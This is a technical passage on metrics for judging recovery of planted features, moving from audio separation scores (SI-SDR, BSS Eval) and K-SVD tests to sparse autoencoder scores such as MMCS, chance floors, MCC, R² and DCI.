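Le Roux and colleagues also argue that the scores of different algorithms are not comparable, because the toolbox fits a new filter to each algorithm's output and so in effect tests each algorithm against a different version of the true source. *The 2018 Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign* (2018) found that refitting the filter during a recording overestimates performance, and switched to one filter for each whole track.

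The loophole had less effect on actual systems. On a standard benchmark of two overlapping speakers, Le Roux and colleagues found that improvements measured with the toolbox were only 0.3 to 0.6 dB higher than those measured with SI-SDR. The gap is small next to improvements of 10 to 15 dB, but some papers had claimed progress based on differences of 0.1 dB.

Allowing a filter can also be useful. Scheibler trained networks to separate speech in echoing rooms, using different versions of SDR as the training objective, then ran speech recognition on the output. With two speakers, the word error rate was 31.6% after training with SI-SDR, 30.2% with a 512-tap filter and 29.4% with a 1,024-tap filter. The improvement therefore appeared in a separate test of quality as well as in SDR. But this result concerns training, and a good training objective can still be a poor way to compare finished systems.

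The same choice arises in interpretability benchmarks that fit a regression from latents to planted features before scoring. A more flexible regression can hide more kinds of error.

### Scores that allow too little

Le Roux and colleagues also describe the opposite fault in the plain signal-to-noise ratio, which allows no distortion. It divides the energy of the true source by the energy of the difference between source and estimate. Suppose a mixture contains speech s and noise n, which are perpendicular and have equal energy. If an algorithm returns the mixture s + n unchanged, the error is n and the score is 0 dB. If it returns the mixture at half volume, the error is s/2 − n/2, which has half the energy of s, so the score rises to 3 dB even though the algorithm has separated nothing. SI-SDR is 0 dB in both cases.

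A recovery score based on the plain squared distance between planted and estimated activations would have the same fault, since shrinking a badly mixed latent could improve its score.

How much this matters in practice depends on the systems being tested. In *Music Demixing Challenge 2021*, Mitsufuji, Fabbro and colleagues (2021) ranked competitors by the plain ratio, having checked how well it agreed with other scores for the best system from an earlier competition. The plain ratio's rank correlation with SI-SDR was at least 0.994 for every instrument, so allowing a change of volume would have made almost no difference for that system.

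### From decibels to cosine similarity

SI-SDR depends only on the angle between the estimate and the true source. Scale the estimate to length 1, and let c be its cosine similarity with the source. The part along the source has length c and energy c², which leaves an error with energy 1 − c². Therefore:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀(c² / (1 − c²))

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Share of energy that is error | SI-SDR |
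|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% | −4.8 dB |
| 0.71 | 45° | 50% | 0 dB |
| 0.8 | 37° | 36% | 2.5 dB |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 6.3 dB |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 9.7 dB |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 16.9 dB |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.2% | 27.0 dB |

At a cosine similarity of 0.9, almost a fifth of the estimate's energy is error. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that share by a factor of nearly ten, which is much clearer in decibels than in cosines. Plascencia's threshold for counting a feature as recovered, 0.95, corresponds to 9.7 dB.

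Decibels also magnify differences between low scores. Vincent and colleagues wanted this because a faint trace of the right instrument sounds different from no trace at all. It is less useful for planted features, where low similarities mostly reflect chance. With 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the chance similarity of about 0.35 corresponds to −8.6 dB, and differences below that level mean little.

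Averages can also mislead. One feature recovered at 0.999 and another at 0.5 average 11.1 dB, while two features recovered at 0.95 average only 9.7 dB, even though most people would prefer the second result.

Because c is squared, SI-SDR ignores sign. This is harmless for sound, because flipping the sign of a whole recording is usually inaudible, but it is a problem for latents with non-negative activations.

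In 2020, Wisdom and colleagues wrote SI-SDR in terms of cosine similarity to fix how it scores silent outputs. Programs add a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator of the ratio to avoid dividing by zero. With the usual formula, a silent output leaves only that constant in both, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0 dB. With the cosine formula and the constant they chose, the same output scores −80 dB. Their first published results had used the usual formula and were too optimistic. A latent that is never active could cause the same error in a score for activations.

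Scheibler showed that angles also determine the toolbox's other scores. Ignoring noise, let c² be the share of the estimate's energy in the target part, and d² the share in the target and interference parts together. Then c² is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the allowed versions of its source, and d² is the same for the allowed versions of all sources. SDR is 10 log₁₀(c² / (1 − c²)), as before. Replacing c² with d² in this formula gives SAR, and replacing it with c²/d² gives SIR. The result holds whether the evaluator allows a constant gain or a long filter.

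### Splitting the error of a learned direction

These projections also work on a latent's decoder direction. First project it onto the planted feature it is paired with, and then onto that feature together with other planted features. Whatever the second projection adds is error along other planted features, which means the latent has merged them. The remaining error lies along none of them. Take three perpendicular planted directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, and a direction u that is perpendicular to all of them:

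| Decoder direction | Cosine with f₁ | Energy along other planted features | Energy along none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂ | 0.8 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.8f₁ + 0.6u | 0.8 | 0% | 36% |
| Equal blend of f₁, f₂ and f₃ | 0.58 | 67% | 0% |

Cosine similarity alone gives the first two latents the same score, even though the first also represents feature 2 and the second represents no other planted feature. Labeling the first latent "feature 1" would therefore leave out part of what it represents. The split also identifies the blend of three features, which Plascencia's definition of a merger does not cover.

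Planted features have an advantage over recorded speech because their true directions are known exactly. Jepsen, Christensen and Jensen (2025), in *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio*, point out that the "clean" recordings in a popular speech benchmark contain background noise. If that noise is 20 dB below the speech and uncorrelated with it, a system that returns perfectly clean speech scores only 20 dB on this ratio.

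In superposition, however, the split fails if the second projection uses every planted feature. When there are more planted directions than dimensions, they normally span the whole space, so any vector is a weighted sum of them. Even a random decoder direction would seem to consist entirely of planted features. Févotte and colleagues warn that their projection routine does not work properly when some sources are weighted sums of others, which is always true when there are more directions than dimensions.

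The second projection must therefore use only a few features, preferably ones chosen before looking at the latent, such as those designed to be active together with the target. Choosing the closest features afterwards makes mergers appear by chance. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, ten features chosen in advance account for about 1.3% of the energy of a random latent, but the ten closest account for about 15%.

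This limit does not apply to activations, because a planted feature's activations over a million inputs form a vector with a million entries. Even 16,384 such vectors span only a small part of that space, so an evaluator can project a latent's activations onto all of them. Vincent and colleagues could likewise separate three instruments from two channels and still measure artifacts, because each signal in their test was a vector of 19,200 samples, however many channels there were. The evaluator should subtract the means from activations before projecting, because two independent features that are each active half the time, always with strength 1, have a cosine similarity of 0.5 but a correlation of 0.

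Artifacts are different for activations. Before the step that sets most entries to zero, a latent's value is a weighted sum of the planted activations plus a constant, so all its error is interference, as with JADE. Only the nonlinear step can produce artifacts, and other planted features may still cause them. Suppose features 1 and 2 are independent, and a latent copies the activation of feature 1 unless feature 2 is also active, in which case it stays at zero. No fixed weighted sum of the planted activations can reproduce this pattern, so part of the error counts as an artifact, even though the latent differs from feature 1 only when feature 2 is active. Le Roux and colleagues similarly caution that a single projection over a whole audio signal may not separate the kinds of error correctly, because modern systems treat different moments of a recording differently.

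## Counting recovered directions: from K-SVD to the first sparse autoencoder tests

Dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that every data vector is a sum of only a few of them. Signal processing researchers worked on it, often to compress or repair images, long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. They usually wanted more directions than dimensions, as interpretability researchers do now. They tested their algorithms on planted directions, and a common score was the number that the algorithm found.

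### The K-SVD test

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published K-SVD, a well-known dictionary learning algorithm, in 2006. It alternates between two steps. First, it keeps the dictionary fixed and picks a few of its directions, called atoms, to represent each data vector. Then it updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the data vectors that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits the remainder.

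To test it, they planted 50 random atoms of length 1 in 20 dimensions. They then made 1,500 data vectors, each a sum of three randomly chosen atoms with random coefficients. They added noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 decibels, and also ran a test without noise. K-SVD started from a dictionary of data vectors and ran for up to 80 iterations, using the true number of atoms per vector, three.

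The three researchers compared each planted atom d with the closest learned atom d̃ by calculating the distance 1 − |d · d̃|. They counted a distance below 0.01 as a success, which requires an absolute cosine similarity above 0.99, or an angle below about 8°. Ignoring the sign is reasonable because K-SVD allows negative coefficients. The researchers ran 50 trials at each noise level, sorted them by the number of atoms found, and plotted the average for each group of ten, so their graph also shows how much the runs varied.

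K-SVD found more atoms than an older algorithm based on probabilistic estimation, though the gap narrowed with a smaller dictionary and more iterations. *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design* also reported a smaller test, with 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,000 data vectors, but each vector combined seven atoms. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels or more, K-SVD found between 94% and 100% of the atoms. The older algorithm had done about as well, but needed three to five times as many iterations.

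Other researchers kept the same threshold. *An Analysis Dictionary Learning Algorithm under a Noisy Data Model* applies it to a different kind of dictionary, in which each data vector is perpendicular to many of the planted directions instead of being a sum of a few.

A cosine threshold of 0.99 excludes partial matches. K-SVD starts with a dictionary of data vectors, each a mixture of three atoms, and an equal mixture of three perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them. An untrained dictionary would therefore have a moderate average similarity to the true atoms, even though almost none of them would count as recovered at 0.99.

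A strict threshold also limits double counting. In this test, two planted atoms can match the same learned atom only if both lie within about 8° of it, and therefore within about 16° of each other. In general, two planted directions can both pass a threshold t with the same latent only if their cosine with each other is at least 2t² − 1. For t = 0.99 this minimum is 0.96, and random directions are rarely that similar.

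A strict threshold gives near misses no credit. If noise tilts every learned atom by 10°, the algorithm scores zero, even though the dictionary may still be good enough for most purposes.

### The first test on sparse autoencoders

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested a sparse autoencoder on data with planted features. They knew it could learn to reconstruct the data, but thought it might use the wrong directions. They were slightly surprised to find that it recovered the planted ones.

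They planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active on an average input. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to be active together. The activations for each input came from this procedure:

1. Draw 512 correlated numbers from a normal distribution whose correlations are random but stay fixed for the whole dataset.
2. Convert each number to its percentile, which lies between 0 and 1. A number at the mean becomes 0.5, and one standard deviation above it becomes 0.84.
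3. Reduce these values so that they fall exponentially from the first feature to the last, which makes the later features rare.
4. Rescale them so that five features are active on average, and use the results as probabilities to switch each feature on or off.
5. Give each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1.

The SAE had non-negative latent activations and decoder directions of length 1. Its training objective was the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which was proportional to the sum of the latent activations.

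To score recovery, the team used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each planted feature fᵢ, take the cosine similarity with every decoder direction dⱼ, keep the highest, and average over the N features:

MMCS = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The score does not depend on the order or number of latents, because it uses only the latent closest to each feature. A score of 1 means that every planted direction appears exactly in the dictionary.

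With 512 latents, recovery was good for penalty coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. Above that range, too few latents were active. Below it, the SAE could reconstruct the data well but still have the wrong directions, so reconstruction error alone could not identify a good setting. Recovery was nearly complete with one to eight times as many latents as features, though MMCS fell slowly as the dictionary grew.

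Larger dictionaries also needed larger penalty coefficients, but only because the code divided the penalty by the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each activation, so the coefficient had to double to compensate. On a chart of coefficient against dictionary size, the good settings therefore formed a diagonal band. The team had tested different dictionary sizes with a coefficient of 0.1, which at eight times the size is equivalent to 0.0125 at the original size, well below the good range. That could explain at least part of the slow fall in MMCS.

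Logan Riggs and a co-author reproduced the toy-data results in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* and published their code, since the original code was proprietary. They later found the cause of the diagonal while extending the work to a small transformer, and reported it in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. After they removed the division, a single penalty worked across a broad range of dictionary sizes.

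Commenters on the original experiment also thought that two features per dimension made the problem too easy. In early 2023, *Minor sparse coding update* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge) raised the ratio to eight, again with 512 features. It also replaced the exponential fall in feature frequency with a power law, which made the rarest features less rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later used a ratio of 32.

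### Choosing settings without the planted features

MMCS can identify the best penalty and dictionary size only when the true features are known. The Conjecture team wanted a method that would also work on a language model, so they tried comparing SAEs with each other. They reasoned that two SAEs that have both found the true features must agree, while two that have failed will probably fail in different ways.

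They trained SAEs of many sizes. For each one, they took every latent's highest cosine similarity with the latents of a larger SAE and averaged the results. This is MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the planted features. With 512 true features, they expected the following:

| Smaller SAE | Larger SAE | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Too few latents | Any size | Lower, because the smaller SAE has to blend features or leave some out |
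| 512 latents | More than 512 | High, because the larger SAE contains the same features and the maximum ignores its spare latents |
| More than 512 | Even more | Lower, because the spare latents of the smaller SAE have no reason to match anything |

Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller SAE has the right number of latents and the right penalty. The team reported such a peak in the toy data, but one reader pointed out that the highest agreement seemed to come from an SAE with half the right number of latents. The reader attributed this to a small SAE learning the most common features and leaving out the rare ones, instead of blending them. Its latents would then reappear in every larger SAE, so agreement would be high even though many features were missing.

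Sharkey and colleagues also looked for dead latents, which are never active on any input. In the toy data, these appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. The signs were much less clear on a language model, and the team acknowledged substantial differences between the two kinds of data.

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) used planted features to test whether agreement between SAEs is a good sign of recovery. They trained two SAEs with 512 latents each on 512 features in 256 dimensions. A latent's similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE had a correlation of 0.625 with its similarity to a planted feature, so latents that agreed were more likely to match a planted feature, but there were many exceptions.

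Some latents were nearly the same in both SAEs but resembled no planted feature. Each SAE had about 5 or about 15 of these, depending on the run. This contradicts the idea that incorrect latents will differ between SAEs, though the exceptions made up at most about 3% of the latents and were seldom active. Restarting the training when too many latents were inactive raised the correlation to 0.668. Marks and colleagues also added a training penalty for disagreement between SAEs, measured by MMCS, and found that these SAEs recovered more of the planted features. Researchers now often measure agreement between training runs on real networks, which have no planted features to check against.

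### What a single score conceals

The Conjecture team noted that MMCS does not detect redundant copies of a feature. A small example shows this and some other problems. Suppose the planted features A, B and C are perpendicular, and an SAE has three latents. Two of them point along A, and the third is an equal blend of B and C, (B + C)/√2. The similarities are:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
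|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Most people would say that this SAE has found one feature, duplicated it, and merged the other two. The usual scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS (average over features) | (1 + 0.71 + 0.71) / 3 | 0.80 |
| The same average over latents | (1 + 1 + 0.71) / 3 | 0.90 |
| One-to-one matching | (1 + 0.71 + 0) / 3 | 0.57 |
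| Features with a similarity above 0.9 | A only | 1 of 3 |

MMCS is fairly high because latent 3 counts twice, once for B and once for C. The score does not show that B and C share a latent or that A has two.

The average over latents is even higher, because the duplicate counts as a second success. Missing features do not affect this average, so three copies of A would score a perfect 1.00, while their MMCS would be 0.33. Anyone reporting an average of maximum similarities therefore has to say which set it runs over. In a comparison of two SAEs, neither set is the ground truth, and the direction of the comparison is easy to overlook.

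One-to-one matching penalises both faults. Latent 3 can match only one of B and C, which leaves the other with the spare copy of A, at a similarity of 0. But the score doesn't show what went wrong, because three latents that each had a cosine of 0.57 with a different feature would get the same score without any duplicates. The individual pairs can also mislead. Latent 3 represents B and C equally well, yet one gets 0.71 and the other 0, depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie.

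The threshold count correctly shows that only one feature has its own latent. However, it scores B and C as if the SAE had learned nothing about them. It is also very sensitive to the threshold, since lowering it from 0.72 to 0.70 raises the count from one feature to all three.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a uniqueness score alongside one-to-one matching. They find the closest planted feature for each latent, then divide the number of distinct features found by the number of latents. Here latents 1 and 2 both track A, while latent 3 tracks B or C, so uniqueness is 2/3. The duplicate lowers the score but the merger doesn't, because latent 3 blends B and C but counts as tracking only one of them.

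A commenter on the Conjecture experiment raised a further problem with averages and asked for a histogram of the similarities. An MMCS of 0.75 could mean that half the features have a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.5, or that every feature has a similarity of 0.75. In the first case, half the features are recovered exactly, while in the second, every feature is about 41° from its closest latent. A histogram, or counts at several thresholds, would distinguish the two.

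### The chance floor for directions

Even a missing feature usually has some similarity to its closest latent by chance. The chance floor is the score that random directions would get, and a short calculation gives its approximate value.

The cosine similarity between a planted feature and a random direction in D dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√D. If the axes are chosen so that the feature lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of that direction's D coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/D, which gives the standard deviation. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution, whose density is proportional to (1 − z²)^((D − 3)/2) for a cosine of z. When D is large, this is close to a normal distribution.

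The highest of many such cosines is much larger than a typical one. A simple estimate of the highest of N values is the level that each has a 1 in N chance of exceeding, so that on average one of them does. For the 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the calculation is:

- The standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1.
- A normal variable has a 1 in 3,200 chance of being more than 3.42 standard deviations above its mean.
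- The chance floor is about 3.42 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The standard deviation in 768 dimensions is 1/√768 = 0.036. They use absolute values, so a direction can also match by pointing the opposite way. This doubles the number of possible matches to 32,768, which puts the floor at 4.01 standard deviations, or about 0.14.

The same method gives approximate floors for the other tests:

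| Test | Directions | Dimensions | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, 2006 (absolute values) | 50 | 20 | 0.52 |
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 | 256 | 0.18 |
| Conjecture update, 2023 | 512 | 64 | 0.36 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 0.34 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (absolute values) | 16,384 | 768 | 0.14 |

The floor depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of directions. Dividing the number of dimensions by four, as the Conjecture update did, doubles the floor. Enlarging the 2022 dictionary eightfold, to 4,096 latents, raises it only from 0.18 to 0.22.

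The second replication provides a check on this calculation. Riggs's co-author trained SAEs on 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer and compared one with 2,048 latents to one with 4,096. The latents' best similarities fell into two groups, one close to 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4. The formula gives 0.31 for 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions, and a simulation with random vectors produced a peak in the same place. So most of the latents, those in the lower group, matched no better than chance.

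Averaging over the two groups can also hide progress. An SAE with 512 latents had a higher average similarity to larger SAEs than the one with 2,048 did, because most of its latents had a close match. The SAE with 2,048 latents had more close matches in total, but its many more unmatched latents lowered its average.

A high floor also means that MMCS can overstate the fraction of features recovered. In the benchmark with 3,200 features, an SAE that recovered half of them perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest would score about 0.67. An MMCS of 0.5 could come from perfect recovery of only a quarter of the features, with chance-level matches for the rest.

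A dictionary of raw data vectors, built without any training, would be a stricter baseline than random directions. In the Conjecture data, a vector with five active, nearly perpendicular features has a cosine of at least about 0.45 with the strongest of them. That is far above the chance floor of 0.18, even though such a dictionary separates no features. A score somewhat above the floor may therefore show only that the latents resemble the data.

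### What the floor means for thresholds

A threshold that is meaningless in one benchmark can be demanding in another. At a threshold of 0.3, a random dictionary would match more than 95% of the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, it would almost certainly match none, because 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations from zero.

Testing each pair for statistical significance doesn't solve this. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* uses a threshold of three standard deviations, which is a cosine of about 0.11 in 768 dimensions. That is reasonable for a single pair chosen in advance, since 99.7% of random pairs fall within it. But a search through 16,384 random directions would find about 44 that pass, so the threshold has to account for the number of directions searched.

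The cosine threshold also has to be high enough to prevent one latent from counting for two features, which is a stricter requirement in low dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as recovered if a latent has a cosine above 0.8 with it. Random latents will practically never reach this in 100 dimensions, where 0.8 is eight standard deviations from zero. But the planted features are also random directions, so a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.34 with its nearest neighbour. A latent halfway between two directions with cosine c has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. For c = 0.34 this is 0.82, so one blended latent would count as recovering both features.

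By the rule above, this can happen at a threshold of 0.8 whenever two features have a cosine above 0.28, and a typical feature in this benchmark has about seven neighbours that close. At a threshold of 0.9, the two features would need a cosine of at least 0.62, which is very unlikely for any pair in the set. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction and its nearest neighbour usually have a cosine of about 0.14. A latent halfway between them has a cosine of only about 0.75 with each, so a threshold of 0.8 is normally enough to rule out such blends.

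## The mean correlation coefficient and the 2026 stress test of identifiability scores

Comparing directions tests only a sparse autoencoder's decoder. Testing the encoder requires comparing latent activations with planted activations, input by input. The usual score for this comes from nonlinear ICA, where an unknown nonlinear function mixes the sources, so there is no gain matrix to score.

### Activation MCC

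Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the encoder on n test inputs and record the planted activations a and the latent activations z.
2. Calculate the correlation between every planted feature and every latent, and ignore the signs.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, which is the assignment problem again.
4. Average the correlations over the pairs.

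The result is the mean correlation coefficient, or activation MCC. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, write it as a formula, for N features and N latents:

MCC = (1/N) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |corr(aᵢ, z_π(i))|

If two features have correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 under the best pairing, the MCC is 0.8. Khemakhem and colleagues also use the score to compare the latents of two training runs, without planted features.

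Two other scores are also abbreviated MCC. In work on sparse autoencoders, MCC often means decoder MCC, which pairs latents with features in the same way but averages the cosine similarities of their directions. In machine learning generally, it usually means the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between a classifier's yes-or-no predictions and the true labels. A benchmark that treats each latent as a detector for one feature could report all three.

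With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC is unaffected only by shifts and rescaling of single components, though Khemakhem and colleagues describe it as unaffected by transformations of single components in general. If a is normally distributed around zero, its correlation with a³ is 0.77 and its correlation with a² is 0. A common variant uses Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. Under this variant, a³ gets a perfect score because cubing preserves the order, but a² still scores 0. In *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations*, Sun, Ng and colleagues (2024) instead train a small network on part of the test data to predict each true component from its estimate, then calculate MCC on the rest.

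Rank correlation is a poor choice for sparse features. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, with a random strength between 0 and 1, and a latent is active on exactly the same inputs but with unrelated strengths. The Pearson correlation is about 0.75, but the Spearman correlation is above 0.999, because the 99% of inputs with zero activation share one rank and all the active inputs have ranks far above it. For sparse features, the Spearman correlation therefore measures little more than whether the latent is active on the right inputs.

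### R² and DCI

R² has the same form as explained variance, but applies to the planted activations instead of the data vectors. A regression predicts each planted activation from all the latents together, and R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of that activation. The score is the average R² over features. The rotated axes earlier had a perfect score with linear regression, because any invertible linear map of the planted activations has an R² of 1.

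DCI, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It also starts by predicting each feature from the latents, but then looks at which latents the prediction uses. The importance Rᵢⱼ is the contribution of latent i to predicting feature j, such as the size of its weight in a linear regression. Disentanglement measures how far each latent's importance is concentrated on a single feature:

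- Divide the importances of latent i by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂, …, p_N that add up to 1.
- Calculate their entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is 0 if one feature has the whole share and log N if all shares are equal.
- The latent's score is 1 − H / log N.

The overall score averages over latents, weighting each by its total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each feature's importances across the latents, and informativeness measures prediction accuracy. Papers often report only disentanglement, so "DCI" below refers to disentanglement alone.

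Dividing by log N makes mergers hard to see in large benchmarks. A latent that is equally important for two features has an entropy of log 2. It scores 0.5 in a benchmark with four features but 0.93 in one with 16,384.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers published between 2020 and 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, a related field in which the hidden variables may cause one another. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in 9 and DCI in 2. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to score the recovery of single components and R² for subspaces.

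### Encoders built by hand

A trained encoder may get a surprising score because of its training or because of the scoring method. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues ruled out training as a cause by using a formula to calculate the latents from randomly drawn planted activations. They therefore knew in advance whether an encoder was perfect, mixed or useless. Unless stated otherwise, they used 1,000 samples and five features, and averaged over five repetitions.

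They proposed four properties that a good score should have:

- **Correlation.** The score depends only on the encoder, however strongly the features are correlated with each other.
- **Dropped features.** The score is 1 if the encoder recovers everything that varies independently, and lower if it misses any of it.
- **Surplus latents.** Extra latents do not change the score if the encoder still recovers the same features to the same standard.
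- **Random latents.** An encoder that ignores its input scores about 0.

In a preliminary check, the 2026 stress test applied each score to a perfect encoder while varying the data. MCC and R² stayed near 1, but DCI fell when one feature was a fixed function of another, such as its cube, because the latent for either feature can then predict both.

### Correlated features

To test the effect of correlation, Joshi and colleagues drew normally distributed activations with the same correlation ρ between every pair of features. They compared a perfect encoder with one that mixed all the features linearly. As ρ rose, the mixing encoder's MCC rose to as much as 0.97, almost the same as the perfect encoder's.

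Two features are enough to derive the effect. Let a₁ and a₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let each latent contain its own feature plus a fraction ε of the other:

z₁ = a₁ + εa₂ and z₂ = εa₁ + a₂

The covariance of a₁ with z₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of z₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(a₁, z₁) = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

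By symmetry, a₂ and z₂ have the same correlation. The opposite pairing has ε + ρ in the numerator, which is never larger when ε is between 0 and 1, so the formula also gives MCC. Here are some values for a partial mixture and for a complete merger, in which both latents are simply a₁ + a₂:

| Correlation between the features | MCC, ε = 0.5 | MCC, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
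| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Each column shows results for a single encoder, so only the data change from row to row. When two features are highly correlated, any blend of them correlates highly with both. At a correlation of 0.9, two identical latents score 0.97 even though they do not distinguish the features. At 0.5, the inflation is smaller but still larger than many differences between methods.

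Joshi and colleagues state that MCC approaches 1 for mixed encoders as ρ approaches 1, but this holds only if the weights in each latent do not cancel. The latents a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, which are the axes rotated by 45°, are a counterexample. As ρ approaches 1, the sum's correlation with each feature approaches 1, while the difference's approaches 0. MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9, and approaches 0.5. Correlation between features can therefore raise or lower MCC, although exact cancellation is unlikely in a random mixture.

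Joshi and colleagues report the opposite error for DCI, which fell almost to zero for mixed encoders even though these encoders had lost no information. Whether this is an error depends on the standard of recovery. A low score is appropriate if recovery requires a separate latent for each feature, but even then the score should distinguish a mixed encoder from a random one, and a score near zero does not.

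For correlated features, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², which did not change with ρ in this test. However, the mixed encoders were invertible, and R² is always 1 for invertible encoders. If the encoder loses information, R² depends on ρ as well. For the complete merger in the table, R² is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.5 for independent features and 0.95 when ρ is 0.9. R² also does not measure whether each feature has its own latent.

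A high MCC score on correlated data can still reflect real recovery. Bing and colleagues used MCC as their main score for recovering variables that influence one another, and their method scored close to 1 with up to 30 variables. Two comparison methods scored poorly on the same kind of data, so the correlations did not give every method a high score. Their method also did equally well when the variables had no influence on one another, which correlation cannot explain. Controls like these are a practical way to check an MCC score when the planted features are correlated.

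### Dropped features

For this test, Joshi and colleagues planted ten features and let the encoder keep only some of them, each perfectly. MCC was 1 even when the encoder kept only one feature, because the score averages only over matched pairs. With independent features, R² was about equal to the fraction kept, so it was about 0.1 for a single feature.

Counting each unmatched feature as zero and dividing by the number of planted features instead of the number of pairs would fix this case, since MCC would then also be 0.1. The denominator matters just as much for sparse autoencoders with fewer latents than planted features.

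The paper proves that with independent features and unlimited data, DCI disentanglement stays at 1 no matter how many features the encoder drops. A feature that no latent predicts has zero importance, so it doesn't count in the weighted average. But in the main experiment, DCI declined steadily as the encoder dropped features. This may be because some regression software scales the importances for every feature to add up to 1. A dropped feature would then keep its full weight, spread over unrelated latents.

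An encoder can drop a feature without losing information. In the electrical circuit from the discussion of identifiability, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. The four quantities have two degrees of freedom, so an encoder that keeps only temperature and current keeps all the information.

Joshi and colleagues tested both kinds of redundancy. When one of the ten features was the cube of another, an encoder that dropped the cube still had an R² and a DCI near 1, because the regression could calculate it from the other feature. When the redundant feature depended on two others together, as voltage does, omitting it lowered both scores as if information had been lost. A flexible enough regression could learn such a relationship, but theirs did not. MCC was 1 in every case, so it could not distinguish harmless omissions from harmful ones.

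### Surplus latents

Sparse autoencoders often have more latents than the data has features. Joshi and colleagues built several encoders of this kind for independent features, with up to ten latents per feature. The results depended on what the extra latents did:

| What the latents contain | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|
| Rescaled copies of single features | MCC, R² and DCI all stay stable |
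| Parts of a feature, spread over several latents | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 |
| Linear mixtures of all features | DCI rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |

In the second case, an encoder with two latents per feature replaces each activation a with sin a and cos a. With more latents, it divides the range of a into intervals and gives each interval its own latent, so exactly one latent per feature is active on any input. The latents together still determine the feature, but one-to-one matching compares it with only one of them. As the number of latents per feature rises from two to ten, each latent covers less of the feature, so MCC falls. DCI stays near 1 because each latent still relates to a single feature. The arrangement resembles feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. Researchers disagree about whether such splitting should count as a success, as the high DCI would suggest, or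 a failure, as the low MCC would suggest.

The rise in DCI for mixed encoders between 1.5 and ten latents per feature is harder to defend, because the additional latents were just more mixtures. Chance alignment probably explains much of it. With independent features of equal variance, a mixture's correlation with a feature is the cosine between the mixture's weights and that feature's axis. In five dimensions, the best of five random directions has an absolute cosine of roughly 0.7 with a given axis, and the best of 50 has roughly 0.9. A larger set of random mixtures will therefore contain some that resemble single features, and a regression can rely on those. By the same calculation, MCC should rise too, and Joshi and colleagues do report inflated MCC for mixed encoders with surplus latents.

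However, with 20 features, 1,600 samples and two latents per feature, all the scores correctly separated mixed encoders from unmixed ones in the cases they were designed for. When an encoder has more latents than this, Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and comparing the encoder with one that has exactly as many latents as features.

### Random latents and the sample-size floor

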